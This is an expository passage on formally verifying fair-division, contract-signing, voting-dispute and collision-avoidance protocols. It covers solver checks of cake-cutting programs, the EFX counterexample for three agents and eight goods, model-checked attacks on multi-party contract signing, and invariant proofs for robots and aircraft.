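No valuations satisfy both lines, because under the first line Alice values the two pieces equally and Bob values the left piece at least as much as the right. The same holds with the pieces swapped if Bob takes the right one, so the protocol is envy-free.

Suppose the programmer had typed 1/3 instead of 1/2. Bob might then take the right piece, worth 2/3 to Alice, and leave her with 1/3. The formula for that path is satisfiable, and the values the solver finds are a counterexample.

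### Turning tastes into lengths

V_A and V_B are unknown functions over the whole cake, and the solver has to rule out envy for every possible choice of them. This made the 2023 formulas hard to solve, and the method worked for only some three-agent protocols. In 2024, Bertram and colleagues found a way to remove the functions from the formulas.

A run uses finitely many points of the cake. Its course depends only on the total value each agent gives to each stretch between those points. One can therefore move all of an agent's value for a stretch into a strip at the stretch's right-hand end, with a length proportional to that value, and treat the rest of the stretch as worthless. The resulting valuation is piecewise uniform, meaning that it has the same density wherever it is not zero.

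In the earlier example, Alice cut a 10 cm cake at 5 cm, and Bob, who likes chocolate, valued the left piece at 13/18 of the cake and the right piece at 5/18. We can replace his taste for chocolate with a taste for two strips, one from 2.4 to 5 cm and one from 9 to 10 cm. Their lengths, 2.6 cm and 1 cm, have the same 13 to 5 ratio. We give Alice a taste for two strips of 1.8 cm each, ending at 5 cm and 10 cm. The protocol then runs exactly as before.

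Every value is now a length, meaning the difference between two positions. If Bob's strips start at z and w, the condition V_B[0, y] ≥ V_B[y, 1] becomes y − z ≥ 1 − w. The formula contains only additions, comparisons and multiplications by constants, so it belongs to linear real arithmetic. Some procedures always reach an answer for such formulas, so one can in principle decide whether any Slice program is envy-free. The translator has to produce a separate copy of the formula for every possible left-to-right order of the cuts, but the number of orders is finite.

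### Giving out each piece only once

An envy-free program can still give the same cake to two agents, so the 2024 version also checks that the pieces don't overlap. It uses a type system, a set of rules about how a program may use each variable. The program may use a variable that holds a piece of cake at most once, either to cut the piece or to hand it out. It also gets a read-only copy, which it can use in any number of queries but cannot cut or give away. A program that gave the whole cake to both Alice and Bob would use the same variable twice, and the type checker would reject it without a solver.

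The checker also rejects some correct programs. In the Surplus protocol, two agents each mark the halfway point of the cake by their own valuation. The agent whose mark is further left gets everything to the left of it, the other agent gets everything to the right of their own mark, and nobody gets the piece in between. A program that cuts the whole cake at both marks before comparing them gives the right result, but fails the check because it cuts the same cake twice. It passes if it compares the marks before cutting.

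Logicians call an "at most once" rule affine. The stricter linear rule, "exactly once", would also rule out programs that throw cake away, but Bertram and colleagues leave it to future work.

Neither check guarantees that a program will produce a division. Slice has no loops, but a program can still get stuck, for example by requesting a piece worth half the cake from an interval worth only a third. The envy-freeness theorem covers only runs that finish, so a program that always got stuck would pass.

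### Which protocols the solver verified

Bertram and colleagues ran the checks on a laptop with the solver z3.

| Protocol | Agents | Paths | Time to write the formula | Time to solve it | Solving time with the 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | 2 | 2 | 1.3 s | under 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| Selfridge–Conway, trimmings discarded | 3 | 216 | 1.1 s | 0.01 s | 0.8 s |
| Selfridge–Conway, complete | 3 | 1,800 | 9.2 s | 0.5 s | 19.4 s |
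| Aziz–Mackenzie for three agents | 3 | 93,384 | 2 min 4 s | 6.8 s | – |
| Waste Makes Haste | 4 | 1,953,792 | 37 min | 1 min 22 s | – |

The last row is the first nontrivial four-agent protocol verified this way. It comes from Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann's *Waste Makes Haste* and gives each agent a single unbroken interval. Stromquist's theorem shows that no finite protocol can guarantee an envy-free division of this kind if it must allocate all the cake, so this one may leave some of the cake unallocated. It has so many paths because it tries one sequence of cuts after another until an envy-free assignment appears. The formula has 158 million lines, and writing it takes far longer than solving it.

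The four-agent protocol of Aziz and Mackenzie, which allocates the whole cake, is difficult even to write down in Slice. Each verification also covers only a fixed number of agents, whereas the Lean proofs for Aziz's protocol cover any number. Every result in the table depends on z3 being right when it returns "unsatisfiable", and Philipp found that this answer is sometimes wrong.

*Cutting the cake into crumbs* (Lester, 2024) replaces real numbers with whole numbers up to a fixed limit. Its system, Crumbs, supports fewer kinds of query than Slice. Under those restrictions, any protocol that can produce envy can do so with values within the limit, so a finite search is enough. Bertram and colleagues report that Crumbs was about as fast as the 2023 version of Slice on envy-free protocols and much better at finding counterexamples to faulty ones, which designers need while a protocol is unfinished.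 Their 2024 version is faster than both on correct protocols and also finds counterexamples efficiently. Crumbs does not check disjointness.

### Goods that nobody can cut

If Alice and Bob both want a piano, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other, so no protocol that hands out the piano can be envy-free. A solver would find a counterexample to any proposed protocol. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) lists other cases, such as household belongings after a divorce and athletes in a sports draft. For cases like these, researchers use weaker definitions of fairness.

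Let Xᵢ be agent i's bundle of goods and vᵢ its valuation. A division is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if, for every two agents i and j where j has at least one good,

vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ without g) for some good g in Xⱼ.

A division is envy-free up to any good (EFX) if the inequality holds for every good g in Xⱼ. Suppose Alice has a lamp that she values at 2, and Bob has a piano and a stool that she values at 10 and 1. Without the piano, Bob's bundle would be worth less to her than the lamp, so EF1 allows her envy. Without the stool, she would still value his bundle at 10 and her own at 2, so the division is not EFX. EF1 allows any amount of envy that comes from a single good, so EFX seemed the better standard when researchers proposed it in 2016.

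### The envy-cycle procedure

An EF1 division always exists if an extra good never makes a bundle worth less. In 2004, Lipton, Markakis and colleagues gave a procedure for finding one. It hands out the goods one at a time, always to an agent whom nobody envies. If everyone is envied, some agents must form a circle in which each envies the next, and each of them takes the next one's bundle. Such a circle exists because one can start from any agent, move to someone who envies that agent, and repeat. Since there are finitely many agents, this walk must eventually revisit someone.

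Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol inherit four things:

| | Painting | Clock | Piano | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Carol | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The painting goes to Alice, the clock to Bob and the piano to Carol, since each has nothing for the others to envy before receiving a good. Alice then envies Bob, Bob envies Carol and Carol envies Alice. They exchange bundles so that Alice gets the clock, Bob the piano and Carol the painting. Each now has a good that they value at 5 and envies nobody.

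The rug can go to anyone, say Alice. Bob then envies her, because he values her clock and rug at 9 and his piano at 5. Without the rug, her bundle would be worth only 2 to him. The division remains EF1 because nobody envied Alice before she received the rug, so taking it away would remove any new envy. Passing bundles round a circle also preserves EF1, because the bundles stay the same and nobody ends up with a worse one.

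To prove that the procedure ends, we track two numbers in order, first the number of goods left to hand out and then the number of pairs in which one agent envies the other. Handing out a good lowers the first number. Passing bundles round a circle leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second, because everyone in the circle now envies fewer bundles and everyone outside it sees the same bundles as before. In the example, the second number drops from 3 to 0.

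The result is not EFX, because even if the clock were removed from Alice's share, Bob would still value her rug at 7, more than his own share. A better division gives Bob the rug, Alice the clock, and Carol the painting and the piano, so that nobody envies anybody.

### A solver finds that EFX can fail

For two agents, cut-and-choose gives an EFX division. One agent splits the goods into two bundles, either of which it could accept under EFX, and the other chooses. Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn proved that EFX divisions always exist for three agents with additive valuations, where a bundle is worth the sum of its goods. The general question stayed open until Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues showed in *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) that an EFX division can be impossible with three agents and eight goods when valuations are not additive.

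For a fixed number of agents and goods, the researchers wrote a logical formula stating that some valuations make every division violate EFX (envy-freeness up to any good). Only the order in which each agent ranks the bundles matters, so the formula needs one true-or-false unknown for each agent and each pair of bundles. Seven goods form 128 bundles and 8,128 pairs, which makes 24,384 unknowns for three agents. After about 30 hours, the solver SPASS-SAT returned "unsatisfiable", so an EFX division always exists for three agents and seven goods. The researchers had expected the opposite. The solver also produced a 35-gigabyte certificate, which a separate program checked. The researchers proved in Lean that their encoding is correct, but that proof does not cover the C++ program that wrote out the formula.

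Eight goods looked hopeless, since six had taken the solver less than a second and seven more than a day, so the researchers split the problem into cases. They took the first seven comparisons between bundles that the solver had settled in the seven-good proof, adapted them to eight goods, and tried a few of the 128 possible combinations of answers. One combination was satisfiable, and the solver found the valuations in about 20 hours. Three independent programs then checked every division of the eight goods and confirmed that none is EFX. This result is much easier to check than the seven-good one, because there are only 3⁸ = 6,561 divisions.

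### Why eight goods are enough

The solver's counterexample consisted of three rankings of all 256 bundles, with no visible reason why EFX should fail. In May 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations*, gave compact versions that a person can check, in which the agents' preferences are identical except for the names of the goods. Akrami and colleagues developed a similar one with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It has two goods each of types A, B and C, and two single goods, x and y. Alice values a bundle according to the highest row that applies:

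| The bundle contains | Value to Alice |
|---|---|
| B, C and x | 7 |
| A and y | 6 |
| B and C | 5 |
| A and x | 4 |
| y and either B or C | 3 |
| A and either B or C | 2 |
| any other good or goods | 1 |

Bob's table is the same with A and B exchanged, and Carol's is the same with A and C exchanged.

Leaving the top row aside, everyone needs at least two goods. If an agent had only one, another agent would have at least four, which would still contain a better pair after one was removed. The agents' favourite pairs overlap, and checking the cases leaves a single EFX division, apart from versions that rename the agents. Alice gets A and y, Bob gets B, C, C and x, and Carol gets A and B. The top row rules out this division, because Bob's bundle without one C still contains B, C and x, which are worth 7 to Alice, while her own bundle is worth only 6 to her.

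The top row could still make some other division EFX, if an agent received the triple it values at 7. Only one agent can, because there is only one x. Suppose Alice receives B, C and x. Without the C, her bundle would be worth 4 to Bob, so he needs either B and y or A and C. By the same reasoning, Carol needs either C and y or A and B. If Bob took B and y, no y or B would be left, and Carol could have neither of her pairs. Likewise, if Carol took C and y, Bob could have neither of his. So Bob has A and C, Carol has A and B, and only y remains. If the agent who receives y has a B, Bob values that B and y at 6 but his own bundle at only 5. Otherwise that agent has a C, and Carol values that C and y at 6 but her own bundle at only 5. In either case the pair remains after some other good is removed from the bundle, so no division is EFX.

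The example depends on a sharp disagreement over how to split the goods A, B, C and y. Alice values the two halves of the split Ay | BC at 6 and 5, and the two halves of By | AC at 3 and 2. Bob's values are the reverse. Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues (2026) proved in *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* that every three-agent counterexample needs a clash like this between every two agents. In such a clash, each agent prefers both halves of one split to both halves of the other, and the two disagree about which split is better. ChatGPT found the central step of one of the paper's two proofs. Agents with additive valuations can never clash in this way, because they value the two halves of any split at the same total, so both halves of one split cannot be worth more than both halves of another.

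### Where an EFX division exists

EFX can fail even without complementary goods such as B and C, which are worth 1 each but 5 together in the table of Alice's values. EFX depends only on how agents rank bundles, and Akrami and colleagues show that submodular valuations, where a good adds less to a larger bundle than to a smaller one, can produce a suitable ranking. However, their general construction makes the values nearly equal. With eight goods, every non-empty bundle is worth at least 255/256 of the best one, so the remaining envy is tiny.

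It therefore matters how close a division can come to EFX. A division is α-EFX if each agent values its own bundle at least α times as much as any other agent's bundle after any one good is removed from the other bundle. Using a separate example, Akrami and colleagues prove that no α above about 0.957 is always achievable for submodular valuations. Mackenzie and Suzuki lower this bound to about 0.891 for the wider class of subadditive valuations, where two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their values. A 1/2-EFX division always exists in both classes. If valuations are required only never to fall when goods are added, no positive α is always achievable.

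| Agents and valuations | Does an EFX division always exist? |
|---|---|
| 2 agents, any valuations | yes |
| n agents, at most n + 3 goods, any valuations | yes |
| 3 agents, 7 goods, any valuations | yes |
| 3 agents, additive | yes |
| n ≥ 4 agents, n + 4 goods, any valuations | open |
| n ≥ 3 agents, n + 5 or more goods, submodular | no |
| 4 or more agents, additive | open in general; yes for 4 agents and up to 9 goods |
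| 4 or more agents, additive chores | no |

"Any valuations" here means any valuations under which an extra good never makes an agent worse off. The result on chores comes from Wentao He and Biaoshuai Tao's *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026), which leaves the case of three agents open.

The additive case for goods matters most in practice, since people who divide an estate usually price each item and add up the prices. It was still open at the end of November 2026, when *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (Prakash HV, 2026) raised the α achievable for any number of agents from about 0.618 to 0.648. The method extends the envy-cycle procedure by letting some agents lose value and returning some goods to the pool. The number of goods left and the number of envious pairs therefore need not fall, so the termination proof uses a different ordered list of quantities that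 improves at every step. Prakash HV developed the proof with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the existence of the division has been checked in Lean.

### Specifications that no protocol can meet

Suppose a specification requires a protocol to return an EFX division for all submodular valuations. No protocol can meet it, but a check like Slice's might not reveal this, because it covers only runs that finish. A program could try every division, return the first one that is EFX, and get stuck if there is none. Every finished run would be fair, so the program would pass. The problem would appear only if someone tried to prove that the program always reaches an outcome.

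A designer should therefore find out whether a fair outcome always exists before verifying a protocol that promises one. For a few agents and goods, a solver can sometimes settle this, as it did for EFX. If a fair outcome doesn't always exist, the specification can ask for EF1 or for α-EFX with an achievable α. It can also let the protocol leave some goods unallocated. Mahara proved that n agents can always reach an exact EFX division by leaving out at most n − 2 goods, which is at most one good for three agents. Or the specification can let the protocol report that no EFX division exists, which a program can establish for three agents and eight goods by checking all 6,561 divisions.

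## How are exchanges with a referee verified?

When Alice and Bob sign a contract by email, neither wants to sign first. They could both send their signatures to a referee (a trusted third party), which makes the exchange fair by passing them on only once it has both. But then the referee has to handle every message of every contract. In optimistic contract signing, the parties deal with each other directly and contact the referee only if something goes wrong. This reduces the referee's work but makes the protocol much harder to get right, and researchers have found errors in several published designs.

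### Why two signers cannot manage alone

Even and Yacobi showed in 1980 that no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange without a third party. At the start, neither Alice nor Bob can produce the other's signature, and at the end both can. Each message adds only to what its recipient knows, so one of them must get the other's signature first and can then stop. Sending messages simultaneously does not help, because a dishonest party can read the other's message before deciding whether to send its own.

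Some protocols reduce this advantage without removing it. If the parties reveal their signatures a few bits at a time, whoever stops is only a few bits ahead, though a party with a faster computer may work out the missing bits first. Other protocols hide which round is decisive, so a party that wants to stop at the right moment has to guess. With 100 equally likely rounds, the guess would succeed about 1% of the time.

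### Promises that the referee can enforce

In an optimistic protocol, the parties exchange promises before they exchange signatures. The promises are private contract signatures, a cryptographic tool from 1999. The referee can convert Alice's promise to Bob into her ordinary signature, but Bob cannot. Bob could also have forged the promise, so showing it to an outsider doesn't prove that Alice made it. Only Alice, Bob and the referee can tell a real promise from a forgery.

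Two signers need four messages. Alice sends a promise, Bob sends one back, Alice sends her signature, and Bob sends his. If Bob's promise does not arrive, Alice asks the referee to abort. If Alice's signature does not arrive, Bob asks the referee to resolve the exchange by converting her promise into a signature in return for his own. Alice can also ask the referee to resolve the exchange if Bob's signature does not arrive.

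The referee grants the first request and stands by that decision. If Alice dishonestly asks for an abort after receiving Bob's promise, his later request to resolve will fail, but the referee will not enforce the promise she holds. This works only if messages to and from the referee eventually arrive.

### Claims about strategies

Besides being fair, a contract-signing protocol should be timely, meaning that each signer can always finish instead of waiting forever. It should also be abuse-free, meaning that no signer or group of signers can prove to an outsider that it has the power to decide whether the contract holds. *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing* (Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov, 2005) gives an example of abuse in which Alice, who is selling a house, starts signing a contract with Bob just to make Charlie raise his offer.

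Abuse-freeness only prevents a signer from proving that they have the power to decide the outcome, because the power itself is hard to avoid. An optimistic signer prefers to wait a while before contacting the referee. Chadha and colleagues cite a theorem that in any two-signer protocol, if one signer is optimistic, the other will at some point be able to decide the outcome.

All three properties concern what agents can bring about regardless of what the others do, so they are claims about strategies. If one run ends with a contract and another ends without one, Bob's moves may have determined which outcome occurred, so the two runs do not show that Alice can choose between them.

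Alternating-time temporal logic can express such claims. It uses □ (always) and ◇ (sooner or later), as in the traffic-light formula, and adds agents' names in double angle brackets. The formula ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩◇p means that Bob has a strategy that makes p true sooner or later, whatever everyone else does. The symbol ∀ means "on every run" and ∃ means "on some run".

If stop_B stands for "Bob has finished", timeliness for Bob is

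∀□ ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩◇ stop_B

or, in words, "at every moment of every run, Bob has a strategy for finishing". For fairness, let out_B stand for "someone else holds Bob's signature" and full_B for "Bob holds everyone else's signature". The formula is

∀□ (out_B → ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩◇ full_B)

or "whenever someone else holds Bob's signature, Bob has a strategy for getting everyone else's".

For abuse-freeness, suppose Carol is a third signer and Alice and Bob work together against her. Let proof_C stand for "Alice and Bob can prove that Carol is taking part" and got_C for "Alice and Bob both hold Carol's signature". The formula is

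¬∃◇ (proof_C ∧ ⟨⟨Alice, Bob⟩⟩□ ¬full_C ∧ ⟨⟨Alice, Bob⟩⟩□ (stop_C → got_C))

In words, no run reaches a point where Alice and Bob can prove that Carol is taking part, can prevent her from getting both their signatures, and can ensure that they both have hers by the time she finishes.

The model checker Mocha tests such formulas on a finite model. One can find the states from which Bob can force an end by starting with the set of states in which he has finished, adding every state from which he can force the next step into the set, and repeating until no more states can be added. If the set then contains every reachable state, the protocol is timely for Bob.

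When a strategy formula fails, however, Mocha does not produce a run that shows why. Chadha and colleagues therefore proved that if a protocol is timely for Bob, it is fair to him exactly when no run reaches a state in which he has finished, someone else holds his signature, and he lacks at least one other signer's. Mocha can search for such a state and print the run that leads to it.

The shortcut fails without timeliness. Suppose Bob sends Alice his signature and can't finish until he receives hers. If she never replies, he never finishes, so the run never reaches the forbidden state, even though Alice has his signature and he doesn't have hers.

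### Four signers and two lists

With more than two signers, the referee sometimes has to reverse its first decision. Suppose Bob gets an abort at the start but dishonestly carries on. Carol later sends out her signature, Bob withholds his, and Carol asks the referee to resolve. If the referee refused, the others would have her signature and she would have no contract. The referee must therefore be able to overturn an abort without harming an honest signer who stopped because of it.

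Garay and MacKenzie's 1999 protocol was the first optimistic one for any number of signers. The signers exchange promises of rising levels before they exchange signatures. A high-level promise shows that its sender was still taking part at a late stage, so a sender who had received an abort earlier was cheating. With three signers, the main exchange takes 20 messages and the referee must be ready for 14 different resolve requests. With four, it takes 41 messages and the referee must be ready for 36. The referee keeps one list of signers who have received an abort and another, called F, which helps it decide when to overturn an abort. Garay and MacKenzie did not clearly explain what F meant.

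Chadha and colleagues found an attack on four signers by hand when they noticed an error in the original proof of correctness, and Mocha then found seven more. In one of the attacks, Alice, Carol and Dave cheat Bob:

1. Carol asks for an abort at the start and gets one, but carries on with the exchange.
2. Alice waits until she has a level-2 promise from Bob, then asks the referee to resolve. She includes only a level-1 promise from Carol, which Carol could honestly have sent before her abort, so the referee refuses. Its rules also make it put Bob on list F. Alice carries on too.
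3. Bob reaches the point where he needs level-4 promises from Carol and Dave, but they stop replying. He asks the referee to resolve and sends it level-3 promises from Alice and Carol. These prove that both carried on after contacting the referee, but the rule for signers on F makes the referee refuse, so Bob has to stop.
4. Dave asks the referee to resolve and sends it level-3 promises from the other three. He is not on F, so the referee applies a different rule, overturns the aborts and sends him a contract with Bob's signature.

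Two dishonest signers out of four can also cause an unfair outcome in which one honest signer gets every signature and the other gets none, though the dishonest pair do not get a full set themselves. Mocha found no attack with a single dishonest signer.

Small changes did not fix the protocol, so Chadha and colleagues rewrote the referee's rules. For each signer who has received an abort, the referee now records the highest level of promise the signer could honestly have sent by then. It overturns the aborts only if a new request contains higher promises from all those signers, which proves that they all cheated. Under this rule, Bob's request in step 3 would have succeeded. Baum-Waidner and Waidner used the same principle in a protocol published in 2000, and Mocha found no flaw in that protocol's fairness or timeliness with up to five signers. The repaired protocol also passed with three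 and four signers.

### A refusal that reveals too much

Checking the original protocol with Mocha for three signers showed that it was fair but not abuse-free, because the referee's signed refusal listed everyone who had received an abort so far. If Carol has sent her promises, Bob asks for an abort, and Alice then asks the referee to resolve, the referee refuses and sends Alice a list with her name and Bob's.

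The rules never allow Alice to ask for an abort, so an outsider who sees her name on the list in the referee's refusal knows that she asked to resolve. A valid request to resolve must contain a promise from every other signer, and the referee checks these promises. Alice can therefore use the refusal to prove that Carol is taking part, even though Carol's promise alone would prove nothing. Alice and Bob can still quit, or carry on dishonestly and get Carol's signature. Chadha and colleagues removed the list from the refusal, while Garay and MacKenzie suggested letting Alice ask for an abort too.

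The abuse-freeness formula above detects this attack only if the model represents Carol's patience. If she may contact the referee at any time, she can prevent Alice and Bob from getting her signature, and the formula holds. Chadha and colleagues therefore added a player that controls how long Carol waits, up to a limit, and put it on Alice and Bob's side. The formula then failed. Mocha also detected the attack without the extra player when they weakened the formula's last condition to require only that Alice and Bob get Carol's signature on some run, rather than have a strategy that ensures it.

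### Chains of aborts

Mukhamedov and Ryan showed that the repaired protocol, which had passed checks with three and four signers, is still unfair with five or more. Their attack uses an abort chain, in which dishonest signers contact the referee one after another while carrying on with the exchange. The referee can never tell from a new request that all the earlier requests came from dishonest signers, so it has to keep refusing in case one of those signers is honest. The last request comes from an honest signer whose signature the others can already obtain. Refusing it is unfair to that signer, but granting it would be unfair to an earlier signer who was honest and had stopped.

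They also proved that no set of rules for the referee can make Garay and MacKenzie's main exchange fair, a result they called resolve-impossibility. The referee sees only the requests, and some sequences of requests are consistent both with a run in which an earlier signer cheated and with one in which that signer was honest. Any answer the referee gives is unfair in one of those runs, so the main exchange itself has to change.

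Mukhamedov and Ryan's replacement, published in 2008, uses n(n − 1)(⌈n/2⌉ + 1) messages for n signers, where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n rounded up. They proved by hand that it is fair and checked this for five signers with the model checker NuSMV. In *Game-Based Verification of Multi-Party Contract Signing Protocols*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later used Mocha to check fairness and timeliness with up to five signers and found no flaw.

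The fairness model for five signers was too large for Mocha, so Zhang and colleagues split it into 16 smaller ones. In each, one of the four signers who can get an abort does so, and one of the other four signers is the victim. They needed to consider only one honest signer at a time, because four dishonest signers can do anything that three can.

In 2009, Mauw, Radomirović and Torabi Dashti found the minimum number of messages needed to rule out abort chains. In their protocols, signers send messages one at a time, and each message can carry every signer's latest promises. Abort chains are impossible exactly when the central part of the message order contains every ordering of the signers. For example, 3121321 contains all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 if one skips the digits in between. The complete exchange among n signers takes n² + 1 messages. Mauw and colleagues conjectured that a protocol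 without abort chains is fair, but ruling out abort chains does not by itself prove fairness.

Zhang and colleagues found that the published three-signer example was unfair because it left out a promise the design method requires. Alice and Carol each contact the referee, receive an abort and carry on with the protocol. When Bob asks the referee to resolve, he can prove that Alice cheated but not that Carol did, because the protocol never required Alice to forward Carol's second promise to him. The repair adds that promise to Alice's last message, which Bob receives before he sends his signature.

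| Protocol | Messages with 3 signers | With 4 | With 5 | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garay and MacKenzie, 1999 | 20 | 41 | – | unfair with 4; not abuse-free with 3 |
| Baum-Waidner and Waidner, 2000 | 24 | 60 | 120 | no flaw with up to 5; not designed to be abuse-free |
| Chadha and colleagues' repair | 20 | 41 | – | no flaw with 3 or 4; unfair with 5 or more |
| Mukhamedov and Ryan, 2008 | 18 | 36 | 80 | no flaw with up to 5 |
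| Mauw and colleagues, 2009 | 10 | 17 | 26 | published 3-signer example unfair; corrected version passed |

The Mocha models cover one contract at a time and leave out the details of the cryptography. They also assume that nobody can eavesdrop on messages to the referee. Earlier work on two signers showed that an eavesdropper on these messages can make the exchange unfair.

### Disputes about ballots

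In an election dispute, the only evidence may be the voter's word against the authority's, and either may be lying. For example, Alice may complain that a ballot she cast is missing from the published list, or that the list contains a ballot in her name although she abstained. In *Dispute Resolution in Voting*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2020) set out what a protocol needs so that anyone can decide who is right.

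The protocol must include a public rule for deciding when the authority is at fault. The rule may use only published data, evidence that someone produces, and messages that other people witnessed. It must provide four guarantees:

- A voter who checks the list and finds a cast ballot missing can show that the authority is at fault.
- So can a voter who abstained but finds a ballot recorded in their name.
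- By the end of the election, every cast ballot is on the list or there is evidence that the authority is at fault.
- The rule never finds an honest authority at fault.

Basin and colleagues call the third guarantee timeliness. Unlike timeliness in contract signing, it concerns when the evidence exists. The dispute can be settled later, but evidence that arrives after the complaint period is useless.

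One example is the voting protocol MixVote. Alice's personal device encrypts her vote and signs the result to form a ballot, which she can cast through any computer. The authority adds its own signature to the ballot and returns it as a receipt. If the ballot is missing from the list of recorded ballots, the receipt proves that the authority received it. Nobody can forge the authority's signature, so a lying voter cannot produce a receipt for a ballot that the authority never received.

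Abstention is harder, because Alice cannot prove that she sent nothing. MixVote therefore requires each ballot on the list to carry a different eligible voter's signature, and the authority counts as at fault if any ballot does not. Basin and colleagues proved that such a check protects abstainers, as long as each voter can cast at most one ballot and abstainers send no messages.

### Evidence before the election ends

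If Alice receives no receipt, an outsider cannot tell whether the authority ignored her ballot or she never cast one. Blaming the authority whenever a voter complains would let liars get an honest authority blamed, while ignoring such complaints would let a dishonest authority discard ballots.

Basin and colleagues identified which communication assumptions avoid this problem. For a broad class of protocols for voting remotely or at polling stations, they found seven minimal combinations of assumptions. A protocol that can record ballots, provide evidence in time and protect an honest authority exists if and only if the election satisfies at least one of these combinations.

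All seven include a reliable path from the voter to the authority, on which nobody can block messages. The computer or machine that handles the ballot must at least pass it on. Outsiders also need a way to find out what happened. Witnesses might watch a ballot box or follow a public ledger, or everyone might trust the voting machine and the record it keeps. Without witnesses or a fully trusted machine, the authority must be certain to answer every valid ballot, over a return path that is also reliable. In a remote election, this could mean that a voter whose computer fails can try others and, as a last resort, get a confirmation at a polling station before voting closes.

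Ordinary internet voting does not meet these conditions because an attacker on the network can block messages. Encrypting the messages or giving each voter a secure offline device does not change this, though both may be needed for privacy.

Basin and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks by an adversary who can read, block and alter messages on insecure channels. For each of the seven combinations, they used it to prove that a simple protocol provides timely evidence and protects an honest authority. They proved by hand that nothing weaker is enough. For MixVote, they used Tamarin to prove most of the properties for a single voter who casts a ballot, and extended these results by hand to any number of voters. These results assume that the authority answers every valid ballot. If it can leave valid ballots unanswered, voters who have a receipt are still protected, but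 timeliness fails.

### Blocked voters and secret votes

The 2020 analysis does not cover voters whom the authority prevents from casting a ballot. It also treats everyone who runs the election as a single authority, so it can show that somebody cheated but not who. *DiReCT Voting* (Martin-Navarro, Larriba and López, 2026) addresses both problems with a protocol in which competing parties collect and count the ballots. Voters can detect that someone has blocked them, identify who did it, and recover while the election is still running. The paper's security analysis assumes that officials and parties may cheat, but only when no public evidence would expose them.

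For in-person voting, *The DROP Protocol* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, 2025) relies on public observers. The observers always reach the correct conclusion about a dispute, but they cannot learn how anyone voted or help someone coerce a voter.

Voters may keep quiet about a missing ballot if complaining would reveal their choice. *Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution in the Improved Bingo Voting* mostly uses the automatic verifier ProVerif to analyse a protocol that lets them complain while keeping their vote secret. MixVote also protects secrecy, because the receipt contains only the encrypted vote. Tamarin proved that MixVote voters cannot show an outsider how they voted, even if they hand over every secret they know, provided the outsider cannot access their personal device.

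## How can one prove that safety limits hold while a conflict is being settled?

When two aircraft are on course to collide, a protocol must eventually decide which one turns, and it must keep them apart in the meantime. The second requirement is a safety property.

The usual method is proof by invariant. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted move preserves, so it holds after any number of moves.

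If a protocol has few rules, researchers can also examine every state. *NASA Langley's Formal Methods Research*, by Butler and Muñoz, describes such an analysis of a plan to let small aircraft use regional airports with no controller present. The model had 24 transition rules. The researchers proved six safety properties and found nine issues, two of which required changes to the rules.

The safety property itself often fails as an invariant. Two robots a centimetre apart and closing fast have not collided, but it is too late for them to brake, so "no collision" will soon become false. The proof needs a stronger condition that excludes such states.

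*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses a condition of this kind for warehouse robots whose corridors cross. At least one of any two robots must be further from the centre of the crossing than its stopping distance plus a margin. A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate b stops within v²/(2b), which is 4.4 metres at 3 m/s with the gentle braking of 1.02 m/s² assumed in the simulations.

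Robots move continuously, so there is no "next move" to check. The researchers instead combine the distances into a number h that is at least zero when the condition holds, and require

dh/dt ≥ −γh

for some positive constant γ. As h gets closer to zero, it must fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. A robot's brakes are sometimes too weak to satisfy this inequality, so the controller may break it by a limited amount, and a wider margin makes up the difference.

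### When two aircraft are in conflict

In air traffic research, a conflict is a predicted loss of separation within a look-ahead time. Let s be the position of one aircraft, the ownship, relative to the other, the intruder, and let v be its relative velocity. If both fly straight, the relative position after time t is s + tv. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dowek (2010), in *Formal Verification of Air Traffic Conflict Prevention Bands Algorithms*, define a conflict as the existence of a time t between 0 and T at which

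(s₁ + tv₁)² + (s₂ + tv₂)² < D² and |s₃ + tv₃| < H.

The third coordinate is altitude. Typical limits are D = 5 nautical miles, H = 1,000 feet and T = 5 minutes.

For aircraft at the same altitude, the determinant s₁v₂ − s₂v₁ can be used to check for a conflict without searching through values of t. Its absolute value divided by the relative speed is the distance at which the aircraft will pass. Ignoring the look-ahead limit, two aircraft that are still separated are in conflict exactly when they are getting closer and this distance is less than D.

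In *State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications*, Narkawicz and Muñoz (2011) give an example in which a fast aircraft is overtaking a slow one 10 miles to its east, with s = (−10, 0) miles and v = (250, −50) knots. The determinant is (−10)(−50) − 0 × 250 = 500 and the relative speed is about 255 knots, so the aircraft will pass 1.96 miles apart after about 138 seconds.

### Choosing a side without negotiating

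With implicit coordination, each aircraft broadcasts only its position and velocity and computes its own manoeuvre, but two manoeuvres that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, if two aircraft meet head-on and one turns right while the other turns left, both swerve towards the same side and may still collide.

The determinant can prevent this. The intruder measures both vectors in the opposite direction, so it uses −s = (10, 0) and −v = (−250, 50). Each term of the determinant multiplies a component of one vector by a component of the other, so the minus signs cancel and the intruder also gets 500. A rule that picks a side from the determinant's sign therefore gives both aircraft the same side.

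"Side" here means each aircraft's path relative to the other. In a head-on encounter, both pilots turn right or both turn left. In the overtaking example, the ownship turns about 10° towards the south and the intruder about 26° towards the north.

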